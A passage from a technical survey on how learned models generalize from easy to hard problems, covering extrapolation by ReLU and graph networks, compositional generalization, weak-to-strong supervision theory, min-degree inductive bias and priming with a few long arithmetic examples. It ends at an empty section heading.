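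Real tables rarely have an exact low rank. Usually a few products explain most of the variation and many others explain a little, with no sharp cutoff. Earlier results for tables with whole blocks missing needed an exact low rank or a sharp drop in the products' importance. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the importance of the i-th product to fall gradually, like i^(−(1+γ)). For ordinary training, their guarantee needs γ > 3 and a condition on the learned functions that they can't ensure in general. A two-stage training procedure works for every γ > 0.

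### Larger inputs as new combinations

Netanyahu and colleagues use the same idea for inputs beyond the training range. Their method, *bilinear transduction*, describes an input x by an anchor x′ from the training data and the difference Δ = x − x′. The prediction is an inner product of a learned function of Δ and a learned function of x′.

Suppose the true function is x² and the training inputs lie between 0 and 1. To predict at 1.5, the learner can use the anchor 0.8 and the difference 0.7. It has seen anchors of 0.8, and it has seen differences of 0.7, for instance between 0.1 and 0.8. It has never seen the two together, because their sum is above 1. But

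(x′ + Δ)² = x′² + 2x′Δ + Δ²

is a sum of three products, so this is a table of rank three with one continuous row index and one continuous column index. If the learner has found the right functions, it predicts 0.64 + 1.12 + 0.49 = 2.25, which is correct. The method cannot reach inputs above 2, because no anchor and no difference in the training data is larger than 1.

The guarantee is that the mean squared error on the target is at most

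κ² (1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

times the error on the source, provided the source error is small enough. Here κ measures how well training covers the three known blocks, M is the largest possible answer, and σ is small if some of the products hardly vary in the block opposite the missing one. In the example, that block covers only short ranges of x′ and Δ, over which the three products are hard to tell apart. The factor is therefore more than 100 million. Fitting a quadratic directly has an error ratio of only 254 for hard inputs between 1 and 2, so this guarantee is very loose. The appeal of the method is that the functions of Δ and x′ can take almost any form, so nobody has to know in advance that the answer is a quadratic.

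Bilinear transduction requires a useful notion of subtraction. Numbers, positions and shapes have one, but it is unclear what the difference between two proofs would be.

### Combinations of many parts

With many parts, the number of combinations grows so fast that training data can include only a tiny share of them. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, state exactly when the seen combinations determine the rest. In their models, a set of attributes determines a distribution over hidden concepts c, and the concepts produce the data. For attributes a and a fixed baseline a₀, the *attribute potential* is

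log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀).

Two models that agree on all the seen attributes may encode the hidden concepts differently, so the theorem uses a translation τ between their encodings. Under some regularity conditions, the models also agree on the unseen attributes if and only if τ matches their potentials for those attributes too.

This is not automatic, because if nothing ties unseen attributes to seen ones, one can change a model's behavior on an unseen combination without affecting the training data. Yi and colleagues therefore give a sufficient condition that is easier to use. If the potentials are linear in some known description of the attributes, apart from a normalizing constant, then the seen data determine every combination whose description is a weighted sum of seen descriptions, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. For two attributes that do not interact, "both"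 is "first only" plus "second only" minus "neither", which is the product rule from the table of machines on a logarithmic scale. The 2024 paper *Compositional Risk Minimization* also assumes one such term per attribute.

The condition can also cover interactions. Suppose a problem can require any subset of 20 skills, which gives 1,048,576 combinations. If the logarithm of the density contains terms for single skills and pairs but no larger groups, its values on the 211 combinations of at most two skills determine its values on all the others. If it also contains terms for groups of three, the learner needs all 1,351 combinations of at most three skills. The learner cannot tell from data on pairs whether such terms exist, and a problem may be hard because three skills interact.

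*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) starts from even less, with training data in which only one variable at a time differs from zero. Like engression, it uses noise to recover interactions. In the table of machines, the variation between repeated measurements would be a clue. If output varies by the same percentage in every cell, that suggests a product, and if it varies by the same number of items, that suggests a sum.

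Their model adds a separate function of each variable to interaction terms of the form g(β·x + h(ε)), where the noise ε enters before the nonlinear function g is applied. They prove that the training data determine the answers for all combinations of values within each variable's trained range. For the proof, they assume that the total interaction increases with the noise, that the noise is unbounded in both directions, that each g is built from exponentials and is not a polynomial, and that the noise enters different interactions at different rates of growth.

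Results on real data were mixed. Šola and colleagues trained on the effects of single cancer drugs and predicted the effects of combinations. On one dataset, with 11,856 single-drug measurements, their method had a mean squared error of 1.05, compared with 1.68 for an additive network and 2.52 for an ordinary network. On a larger dataset, the additive network did better, at 0.73 to 0.82.

The variety of skill combinations in training can matter more than the number of examples. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of training images, image generators handled unseen combinations better after training on more distinct combinations than after seeing the same ones more often. The paper separately tests skill values outside their training range. For supervision, the result on combinations favors easy problems that mix skills in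 many ways over many versions of the same few types.

Sometimes each step of a solution needs only a small part of the problem. *AnyGoal* (2026), a paper on models that predict how physical scenes change, points out that a combination of parts can then be new even though the inputs to every step are familiar. Column addition works this way, but Shintani's model still failed on three-digit sums after training that covered every local rule. Familiar parts help only if the learner represents the problem in terms of those parts.

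Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, derive that under standard training, a representation that generalizes to unseen combinations of concepts must be a sum of one component per concept, with the components for different concepts at right angles. They found that existing image models have this structure only in part, and that the degree to which they have it correlated with accuracy on unseen combinations. The parts are harder to identify in written reasoning. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) treats them as hidden modules that the learner must recover from examples in which many combinations never occur.

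### Problems that contain both an easy and a hard pattern

An easy feature may let a supervisor correctly label a problem that also contains a hard one. Suppose an engineer correctly labels a program as flawed because it crashes, and the program also contains a subtle timing error that the engineer cannot see. A stronger model might learn from such examples to associate timing errors with the label "flawed", and then recognize them in programs that do not crash.

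Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, build a theory on this. They divide problems into those with only the easy pattern, those with only the hard pattern, and *overlap points*, which contain both. ("Overlap" here does not mean the condition on S and T.) The weak supervisor uses only the easy pattern, so its labels are fairly accurate on overlap points and unreliable on hard-only ones. The student has to learn the hard pattern from the overlap points, so the number of overlap points matters more than the size of the whole dataset.

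Their theorem limits the student's error on hard-only points. Let ε₂ be the supervisor's error rate on these points and a the share of them on which student and supervisor disagree. Let b be the share of correctly labeled overlap points on which they disagree, and u the share on which the student is not robust, meaning that it too often gives similar problems different answers. For each class of problems, the student's error is at most

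a + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − b − u).

The constant c measures how well the two kinds of points are connected. For any large enough set of correctly labeled overlap points, the share of the supervisor's hard-only errors that are similar to something in the set must be more than c times the set's share of all correctly labeled overlap points. If ε₂ and a are both 40%, c = 0.9, and b and u are both 5%, the student's error is at most about 15%. Lowering c to 0.5 raises this limit to 44%, which is higher than the supervisor's error.

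The labels alone do not force the student to learn the hard pattern, because a student that ignores timing errors and looks only for crashes fits the labels on overlap points just as well. The theorem excludes such a student by requiring robustness, since the student would give different answers to two similar programs if only one of them crashed. Robustness is an assumption about inductive bias, and excluding the student this way also requires programs with the same timing error to count as similar.

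Shin and colleagues tested the idea with a small language model supervising a larger one on 19 datasets. The larger model's accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap points in its training data, but where these were scarce or hard to identify, it could do worse than its supervisor. In a simulation with known patterns, most of the improvement came on hard-only points. The patterns are not marked in the real datasets, so the researchers treated as hard-only the problems on which the supervisor was least confident, then looked for other problems that resembled them.

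This account covers a hard-only problem only if its hard pattern also occurs in problems the supervisor can label. If some timing errors never cause a crash or other visible symptom, no overlap point contains them, and adding other kinds of overlap points does not help. Shin and colleagues describe their two-pattern model as a simple version of what probably happens in practice, and suggest extending it to several levels of difficulty. A chain of overlap points might then lead from easy problems to very hard ones, but each link would need problems with patterns from two neighboring levels.

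## What trained neural networks do outside their training range

When many rules fit the easy data, a neural network's architecture, training algorithm and input format determine which one it learns. The no-free-lunch results imply that no such inductive bias suits every task, so a network extrapolates well only when the rule it learns matches the true one. Theorems and experiments on small networks describe some of these biases precisely enough to predict particular successes and failures.

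### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which adds up its inputs with learned weights and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so its predictions must eventually follow a straight line as an input moves away in a fixed direction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that this happens soon after the training data end. They consider points tv that move away from the origin in a direction v as t grows. For a two-layer network f, they prove that

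[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β_v for every h > 0,

where the slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data. The left side is within ε of β_v once t is on the order of 1/ε, so going twice as far roughly halves the remaining deviation. The proof assumes an idealized network that is infinitely wide and learns in infinitely small steps. But in experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the training range.

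Suppose a network learns x² from inputs between −1 and 1 and then continues past 1 in a straight line with the slope at the edge, which is 2. It predicts 5 instead of 9 at x = 3, and 19 instead of 100 at x = 10. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, the networks successfully extrapolated the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin. Straight-line extrapolation also helps explain why the ReLU network in Kalavasis and colleagues' experiment could not continue a product of sine waves beyond its training rectangle.

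A ReLU network can extrapolate incorrectly even when the target is linear. Suppose the true function is x and all the training inputs are positive. Then |x| fits the training data equally well, and a ReLU network can represent both functions, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Linear regression would find x from two points because it can only fit straight lines.

Xu and colleagues give two conditions under which the idealized two-layer network learns a linear function of d inputs exactly. The first is that the training data include d perpendicular vectors and their negatives, which requires only 2d examples. The second applies to a growing random sample, whose support must contain a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a box around the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input was constant in training or some inputs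 were always negative.

Difficulty shifts tend to violate these conditions, as when the leading digits of padded short sums are always zero.

Networks with other kinds of units extrapolate other functions well. Networks of tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, extrapolated tanh functions well but not other functions. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces polynomials of higher degree.

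### Networks built around an algorithm

A designer can use the preference for straight lines by leaving the network only linear steps to learn. The best example is finding shortest paths in a *graph*, a set of nodes joined by edges of given lengths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm updates each node's distance from the start by the rule

d_k(u) = min over neighbors v of [d_{k−1}(v) + w(v, u)],

where w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u. If a node has neighbors at distances 3 and 5, with edges of length 4 and 1, the two routes have lengths 7 and 6, so its new distance is 6.

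A *graph neural network* works in a similar way. It repeatedly updates each node's description from its neighbors' descriptions, using the same small network at every node, so it can run on a graph of any size. In one version, the update takes the minimum of the small network's outputs over the neighbors, so the small network only has to learn to add a distance and an edge length, which is a linear function.

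The more common version sums over the neighbors instead. The small network must then learn a nonlinear function that makes the sum behave like a minimum. It can approximate such a function within the training range, but outside that range it continues in straight lines. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, taking the minimum helped a lot on graphs with new sizes, structures or edge lengths, and much less on graphs like those in training.

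"How Neural Networks Extrapolate: From Feedforward to Graph Neural Networks" conjectures that a network should extrapolate if its architecture or inputs already contain the nonlinear steps and the trained parts only have to learn nearly linear ones. The paper proves this for one simple task, finding the largest number of edges at any node in a graph, using a network that takes a maximum. The proof also requires the training graphs to vary enough. If they are all cycles, for example, every node has two edges and the guarantee fails. In experiments on shortest paths, errors were highest when the training graphs had very few or very many edges.

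Changing the inputs can have the same effect as changing the architecture. To predict how objects move under gravity, the researchers gave the network the quantity mass × displacement / distance³ for each pair of objects. This added no information, but it improved predictions for unseen masses and distances.

In both examples, the designers knew the algorithm or the physical law in advance. The approach can still be useful for problems that nobody can solve, since people may know the form of a solution without knowing the answers. For example, we know that column addition treats every column alike, even for numbers nobody has added. But nobody knows which step should take the place of the minimum in judging a complicated argument or a research plan.

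### Drift toward a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found another pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as image classifiers. As test inputs become less like the training data, predictions often move toward the constant output that would give the lowest average training loss if it were used for every input. For squared error, this constant is the average training label. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each label in the training data. If 30% of the training programs are flawed, the network's predictions tend to move toward a 30% probability of a flaw as programs become less like those in training.

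This was tested on eight datasets, with unfamiliarity measured by how confidently a simple classifier could tell test inputs from training inputs. The more distinguishable the test inputs were, the closer the predictions were to the constant.

Kang and colleagues' explanation is that training concentrates each layer's weights on the few directions that training inputs occupy. Less of an unfamiliar input lies in those directions, so its representation shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the bias terms, the fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input. When they set the representation at a late layer to zero, the network's output was close to the best constant prediction.

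A network's outputs can keep rising in a straight line and also shrink on unfamiliar inputs, because the two findings concern different changes to the input. In the ReLU networks without bias terms that Kang and colleagues analyze, doubling the input doubles the output, so predictions follow a straight line as the input grows. The output shrinks when an input of the same size points in an unfamiliar direction.

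Predictions do not always drift toward the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a classifier, its predictions moved away from the constant, and the representations grew instead of shrinking. When the team blurred photographs of faces, the predictions of a network that estimates age drifted toward the constant. When they added specks of noise, the network predicted higher ages, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. The evidence about text is thin. It comes from one set of product reviews, and the team kept only the new reviewers' texts that the model had misclassified. Models are often less confident on examples they get wrong, so this choice may account for some of the drift.

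A constant prediction is at best a sign that a problem is unfamiliar, and hard problems don't always produce unfamiliar features in the network. Just as the noise may have activated a feature for wrinkles, a program with a subtle flaw may activate the same features as a sound one, and the network then gives a confident wrong answer.

### Low-degree rules for Boolean inputs

Confident wrong answers are easiest to analyze when every input is either 1 or −1. Any function of such inputs can be written as a sum of products of distinct inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). The *degree* of a product is the number of inputs in it. A function's *degree profile* lists the sum of its squared coefficients at each degree, starting with the highest, so the profile of the majority vote is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). One profile is lower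 than another if it has the smaller number at the first place where the two profiles differ.

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) define the *min-degree interpolator* as the function with the lowest degree profile among those that fit the training data exactly. They show that several kinds of network come close to learning it.

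Suppose the target is x₁x₂ and x₂ is always 1 in training. Every function of the two inputs that fits the data has the form

x₁x₂ + (1 − x₂)(a + bx₁) = a + bx₁ − ax₂ + (1 − b)x₁x₂,

because the added term is zero whenever x₂ = 1. The degree-2 coefficient vanishes when b = 1. The squared degree-1 coefficients then add up to 1 + a², which is smallest when a = 0. The min-degree interpolator is therefore x₁.

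| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Target x₁x₂ | Learner's answer x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | No | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | 1 | −1 |

The learner is right whenever x₂ = 1 and wrong whenever x₂ = −1. The rules f and g on the three-bit cube, which agreed on all the easy corners and disagreed on all the hard ones, are another case of this kind. If we write the bits 0 and 1 as 1 and −1, f is x₁ and g is x₁x₃, so a learner with this bias picks f, which is correct if the third bit has no effect.

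Abbe and colleagues prove that this happens in a *random-feature model*, a network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so that training adjusts only the output weights. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared output weights. A product of k inputs shows up only faintly in random features. Giving it a coefficient c takes a sum of squared weights of about c²dᵏ, where d is the total number of inputs, including irrelevant ones. For the mixture (1 − α)x₁ + αx₁x₂, the total is therefore roughly

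d(1 − α)² + d²α²,

which is smallest at α = 1/(d + 1). With 15 inputs, the true product gets about 6% of the weight and x₁ gets the rest. As d grows, α goes to zero and the learner approaches the min-degree interpolator. The theorem requires a target that depends on a fixed number of the inputs and units that can express products of every relevant degree.

Abbe and colleagues also prove that two kinds of linear network ignore an input that is constant in training, if their initial weights are small enough. The evidence for transformers is experimental. Transformers in which every position can attend to every other came very close to the min-degree interpolator on three test functions of 15 inputs. Ordinary multilayer networks learned mixtures that kept part of the higher-degree function.

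The bias was less consistent in transformers in which each position can attend only to earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues trained these transformers to compute the product of two of 16 bits, with one of the two always set to 1. Without position embeddings, which tell a transformer where each item is, the learned coefficient on the true product was 0.15 or less for six of the eight placements of the two bits they tried. For one of the other two placements, the transformer learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁ instead of x₀x₁. When x₀ changes to −1, this gives −0.10x₁, which has the right sign but is far from the correct −x₁.

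The same bias explains some failures on longer problems. Suppose problem size is the number of inputs equal to −1, the target is x₁x₂, and training never includes two −1s. The min-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which outputs −3 instead of 1 when both inputs are −1. For the product of 15 inputs and training data with at most six −1s, the theorem implies a mean squared error above 9 million, even though every correct answer is 1 or −1.

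A designer who knows something else about the target can sometimes counteract the bias. Abbe and colleagues used a target function whose value stays the same when its inputs rotate around a ring, and they penalized a transformer for changing its output when the inputs changed places. Its error on the unseen inputs fell from 8.14 to 0.95.

### How the architecture changes what counts as low-degree

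Chen and colleagues show that the min-degree description applies to more architectures if other building blocks replace the products of single inputs. Their Theorem 2 covers random-feature models that combine the inputs in fixed ways before the random layer. Such a model learns the fit with the lowest degree in the combined inputs.

Their example has the target 4x₁ + 3x₂, with x₂ always 1 in training. An ordinary random-feature model learns 4x₁ + 3. If the model instead receives only u = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, the theorem implies that it learns a function of the form a + bu. The two training inputs give a = 0 and b = 5, so it learns 5u, which equals the target. Chen and colleagues' own version also keeps the perpendicular combination 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂. By their definition of the profile, the learner would then return 4x₁ + 3 again, because the two combinations together only rotate the inputs. Learning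 the target therefore requires dropping the second combination, so the designer must know the ratio of 4 to 3 in advance.

Theorems 3 and 4 concern position embeddings in a simplified transformer. For an input of length n, its output is

A(1, n)x₁ + A(2, n)x₂ + … + A(n, n)xₙ,

where each weight A(i, n) depends only on the positions i and n. *Absolute* embeddings give each position its own learned vector, and the weight comes from the vectors of the two positions. *Relative* embeddings make the weight depend only on the distance n − i.

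Suppose the task is to output the entry just before the last one, and the training inputs have at most three entries. An input of length 5 needs the weight A(4, 5). By Theorem 3, training with absolute embeddings leaves all weights between positions beyond the training length at zero, so the output is 0. With relative embeddings, A(4, 5) equals A(2, 3), which the model has already learned, so its output is correct at every length. The building blocks in Theorem 4 are patterns that repeat at every position, so copying the entry before the last takes a single coefficient. Chen and colleagues prove that this model succeeds exactly when every distance the target uses also fits within the training length, so it fails on a task that needs the entry five places back.

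Relative embeddings do not solve written addition by themselves, because the distance between digits in the same column changes with the length of the numbers. The 1 and 3 in 12+34 are three characters apart, while the 1 and 4 in 123+456 are four apart. Chen and colleagues therefore designed an embedding that compares the digits' distances from markers such as the plus sign. They trained transformers on four-digit sums with the digits in reverse order and tested them on five-digit sums. The transformer with ordinary relative embeddings failed, while the one with the new embedding succeeded and became nearly perfect with longer training.

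Written intermediate steps also help models solve longer problems, even though they make the text longer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the steps not adding any dimensions to the problem. Writing the answer to a sum digit by digit only adds a third entry to each pair of digits, which stays blank until the model fills it in. If the model starts from the ones digit, each new digit depends only on its own column and the one before it. For example, if the previous column contains 4 and 5, a 9 written below them means there is nothing to carry, and a 0 means there is a 1 to carry. Without the written digits, the model has to work out a whole chain of carries at once.

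### A transformer that used inputs it had never seen vary

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found a case where the min-degree account makes the wrong prediction. The target was the AND of 20 bits, which is 1 if all of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Half of the training inputs were all 1s, and the other half had a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1. The test inputs were similar, except that any 0 was among the last five bits.

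The min-degree interpolator does not depend on the last five bits because they never vary in training. It would output 1 for every test input and be correct on half of them, while the transformer was correct on all of them.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to what is simple for a transformer to compute. One attention layer can search all earlier positions for a 0, and ignoring the last five would make the computation more complicated. They conjecture that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training data, where programs are written in a language whose operations match what transformer layers can do.

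Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because all 20 bits matter to the answer. When they trained a transformer on the product of four bits with one held constant, it almost recovered the true product if there were no other inputs. As they added irrelevant inputs, it soon switched to the product of the other three bits. The formula for random features behaves similarly, since α = 1/(d + 1) is about 33% for two inputs but only 6% for 15. The reply is plausible, but these experiments used products rather than AND. Also, the transformer in Zhou and colleagues' experiment could attend only to earlier positions, which sometimes weakens the bias.

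The conjecture about short programs also predicts which tasks transformers can generalize to longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues could write short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent item and copying a list without repeats, and transformers handled longer inputs on all four. After training on counting sequences of up to 60 numbers, they were almost perfect on sequences of up to 150. The researchers found no short program for ordinary addition, for copying lists with repeats, or for parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is odd. Transformers did not generalize on any of these three.

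Changing the tasks gave better evidence for the conjecture. Addition had a much shorter program when the researchers labeled matching digits with the same letter and reversed the order of the answer. Most transformers trained on sums of more than 40 digits then solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains of carries. With the answer in the usual order, they failed on such sums until the training data included a balanced mix of short and long chains. Writing out intermediate steps made parity learnable, because the model no longer had to track the running result internally. The steps worsened performance at finding the most frequent item, where they required a longer program than the answer did.

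The conjecture is still hard to apply to new tasks. Finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably infeasible, and Zhou and colleagues concede that some restrictions in their programming language may seem contrived. Labels on easy problems also do not show whether the correct rule for hard problems is the shortest one for a transformer.

### Choosing features that repeat

The choice of input features can matter more than the choice of network. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks to predict sin(x) from inputs between −π and π, then tested them between π and 3π. On the test range, a network that received x had an average error of 155.9% of the function's average size. An identical network that received sin(x) and cos(x) had an error of 0.3%. Within the training range, both had an error of 0.3%.

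The periodic features work because they remove the shift. Every test input has the same sine and cosine as some training input, so the network stays within its training range. The experiment shows how much the right features help, but not how to find them, since one of the two features is the target function, sin(x). The training data provide little evidence for choosing these features over others. A polynomial of degree 9 stays within about 1% of sin(x) over the training range and moves far away from it outside that range. If the polynomial had been the true function, the network with periodic features would have had an error of 99.8%.

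Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on telling two such functions apart. Suppose their root-mean-square difference on the training range is ε, and the learner sees n labels with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For any test that uses only these data, the probability of picking the right function is, for at least one of the two, no higher than

Φ(√n · ε / (2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the limit is 52% for 100 labels and 69% for 10,000. For a million labels it is practically 100%, so the theorem no longer rules anything out. It also has no force in the sine experiment, where the labels had no noise. When two rules agree exactly on the easy problems, ε is 0 and the limit stays at 50% however many labels there are.

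Cross-validation is one such test, because its held-out data also come from the training range. Aguilar and colleagues compared it with *near-boundary validation*, which scores the candidates on labeled points just outside the range. In 300 trials with data from sin(x), near-boundary validation chose the periodic features every time and cross-validation chose them 81.3% of the time. For difficulty shifts, the equivalent is to hold out the hardest problems that people can still label. This helps only if the candidate rules differ on those problems. Ordinary addition and the last-four-digits rule differ only when the sum reaches 10,000, so holding out the largest three-digit numbers would not distinguish them.

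### When the right features are not enough

In three other experiments, Aguilar and colleagues gave networks features in which the true function was linear, and the networks still extrapolated badly.

| Task | Correct features | Network, raw inputs | Network, correct features | Linear regression, correct features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x) | Sine and cosine | 155.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| x², trained from 1 to 2, tested up to 10 | Logarithms | 85.1% | 83.3% | 3.2% |
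| Rates of a simulated chemical reaction | Concentrations and their products | 24.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Orbital periods of distant planets, from those of closer ones | Logarithms of distance and stellar mass | 79.0% | 60.9% | 3.8% |

The logarithm of x² is 2 log x, which is a straight line in log x. But log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and up to 2.30 in the test, so the model still has to extrapolate. Linear regression continues the line because it can only represent straight lines. A network can also represent curves that fit the training range equally well. Xu and colleagues' guarantee for linear targets does not apply here, because the training inputs all lie on one side of the origin.

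Networks perform better outside their training range when their features bring test inputs back into it. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to detect tumors in tissue images from three hospitals and tested it on images from another hospital, which stained its samples differently. Converting all images to a common stain raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the network ranks tumors above normal tissue, from 0.754 to 0.984.

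Networks do not reliably learn such features on their own. In one task, the correct label depended only on an item's position within a repeating cycle. Beyond the training length, transformers and two other architectures had errors of at most 0.2% when their position embeddings had exactly the right period, but about 98% to 99% with standard sinusoidal embeddings. Embeddings with adjustable periods could have represented the right period, but training did not reliably find it.

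Too little data can also make the correct features fail. In a test with periodic functions of d variables, they worked only with about 4^d training examples or more, which is 65,536 for eight variables. Partly correct features can even increase the error. When Aguilar and colleagues gave a network the correct periodic features for only some of four interacting variables, its error outside the training range was between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 without any periodic features. When the frequency was 10% too low for every variable, the error was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the correct frequency, even though the network fit the training range slightly better with the wrong frequency.

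## What unlabeled hard problems, a few hard labels or the option to abstain add

A learner depends less on its inductive bias if it has some information about the hard problems. Researchers have studied four ways to get or use this information: collecting unlabeled hard problems, labeling a few of them, letting the model abstain, and testing whether to trust the model on the hard set. The addition example shows how much these approaches differ when H contains only ordinary addition and the last-four-digits rule.

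| Added to the easy labels | What the learner gains | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled five-digit sums | It sees that the two rules disagree on every hard problem | Which rule is right |
| One correct five-digit answer | It can eliminate the last-four-digits rule | Nothing, if H contains only these two rules |
| The option to abstain | It avoids mistakes by declining every five-digit sum | All the hard answers |
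| A test of the whole hard set | It gets a warning not to rely on either rule | Whether the rule it chose was right |

### Unlabeled hard problems

Unlabeled five-digit sums don't change the odds between the two rules, because the correct answers don't affect which sums appear in the list.

Unlabeled problems can help a learner choose between rules if it assumes some link between the answers and how the problems are distributed. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) discusses the *cluster assumption*, that the boundary between "yes" and "no" runs through regions with few problems. This assumption is doubtful for difficulty shifts, because hard problems are often the ones near that boundary.

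Unlabeled problems are more useful for showing which errors matter. Suppose the learner has to use a simple rule, perhaps because people need to understand it, and no simple rule fits all the source labels. Several simple rules may then be equally accurate on the source but make mistakes on different problems. Which one is best for the target depends on which problems are common there, and the learner can find that out only from a sample of target problems. In Ben-David's example, the learner gives each target problem the label of the nearest source problem, then fits a simple rule to those labels.

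Even then, the learner may need an enormous sample. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved this under assumptions that look very favorable. The labeling rule is the same in both distributions, no problem is more than twice as common in the target as in the source, and H has a VC dimension of 1 and contains a perfect rule for the target. For some such H on N possible inputs, no learner can guarantee a target risk of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if its labeled and unlabeled samples together contain fewer than

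√[(1 − 2(ε + δ))N]

problems. With ε and δ both at 0.05, this is 894 for a million inputs, about 80,500 for as many inputs as there are pairs of five-digit numbers, and about 8 × 10^19 for as many as there are pairs of 20-digit numbers.

A small example shows where the square root comes from. Of a million problems, half have the answer "yes" and half "no", in no particular pattern. The source is uniform over all of them, and the target is uniform over either the "yes" half or the "no" half. H contains only the rules "always yes" and "always no". One rule is perfect on the target, but both are wrong on half of the source, so the source labels alone don't help the learner choose between them. The learner can tell which rule is right only if some target problem also appears in its labeled sample. With s labeled and t unlabeled problems, the expected number of such matches is st/1,000,000, so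 it takes about 1,000 of each to expect one match.

The learner can also make up for a small labeled sample with a large unlabeled one. In this case, 100 labeled and 30,000 unlabeled problems give a 95% chance of at least one match. Ben-David and Urner likewise describe settings in which nearly all of the large sample can be unlabeled target problems, while the labeled sample needs only the usual size for the VC dimension. This helps when hard problems are easy to collect. But the matches exist only because the source also produces the target's problems, with labels, so there are none when easy and hard problems don't overlap.

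### How many hard labels it takes to reject a rule

A correct label on a hard problem can eliminate a rule that fits every easy label. A rule that is wrong on 30% of hard problems gets ten randomly chosen hard problems right with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%. The table shows how many labels reduce this chance to 1%, both for a single rule and for at least one of a million rules with the same error.

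| Error on hard problems | Labels to reject one rule | Labels to reject all of a million rules |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13 | 52 |
| 10% | 44 | 175 |
| 1% | 459 | 1,833 |

Rejecting a million rules takes only four times as many labels as rejecting one, because the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. Hard labels only need to reject rules that fit the easy data, so easy labels reduce the number of hard ones needed. However, large neural networks can compute far more than a million rules, including many that fit the easy data but give different answers to hard problems. A few hard labels are therefore better suited to checking a finished model than to training one. If a model correctly answers all of 100 randomly chosen hard problems, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on hard problems is below 3%.

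The learner can also choose which problems to have labeled. If only two rules remain, one correct label on a problem where they disagree is enough to choose between them, and the learner can search the unlabeled hard problems for one. But checking a model's overall error requires a random sample from T. If people label only the hard problems they manage to solve, the model may pass the check and still fail on the rest.

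### Priming

In 2012, Ben-David listed the value of a few target labels as an open question. Later experiments on arithmetic suggest that a few can help a lot. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three. The models failed completely at multiplying six-digit numbers by three-digit ones. When 50 of the 5,000 training examples had a 35-digit number as the first factor, accuracy reached nearly 100% for both 5-digit and 35-digit numbers.

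The team calls this *priming*. It did not work with fewer than 25 long examples, and the number needed grew slowly with the size of the training set, from 30 for 1,000 examples to 100 for 100,000. Fine-tuning, which here means training on short examples first and long ones afterward, took about 1,000 long examples, and the model forgot how to multiply the short numbers.

The count of 50 may understate how many hard labels the model trained on. Jelassi and colleagues write that each training example fixes only the first factor, and the program draws a new second factor each time. If this also applied to the long examples, the model trained on only 50 different 35-digit numbers but tens of thousands of products involving them.

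Priming also worked only for the lengths it included. A model primed with 35-digit numbers did not learn to multiply numbers with 6 to 34 digits, and a model primed with even lengths failed on odd ones. When 500 priming examples covered all lengths from 6 to 35, accuracy was above 95% at every length. Jelassi and colleagues note that 500 examples would be far too few to learn these multiplications from scratch, so the model must have learned much of the method from the short examples.

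*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) found a similar effect for addition. Adding 100 six-digit sums to a training set of about 150,000 three-digit sums greatly improved accuracy on six-digit sums. The effect was much weaker in transformers that attend only to earlier positions, where adding 500 six-digit sums raised six-digit accuracy to only 59% and reduced accuracy on three-digit sums.

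Priming is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem of Chen and colleagues, which assumes that training includes no long examples. They explain that a model trained only on three-digit sums may ignore every digit beyond the third, but a few five-digit sums are enough to show that this shortcut fails. The result on odd and even lengths fits their explanation, because examples of even length don't determine the answers for odd lengths, and these models' inductive bias did not lead them to the correct ones.

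### When the hard labels are wrong too

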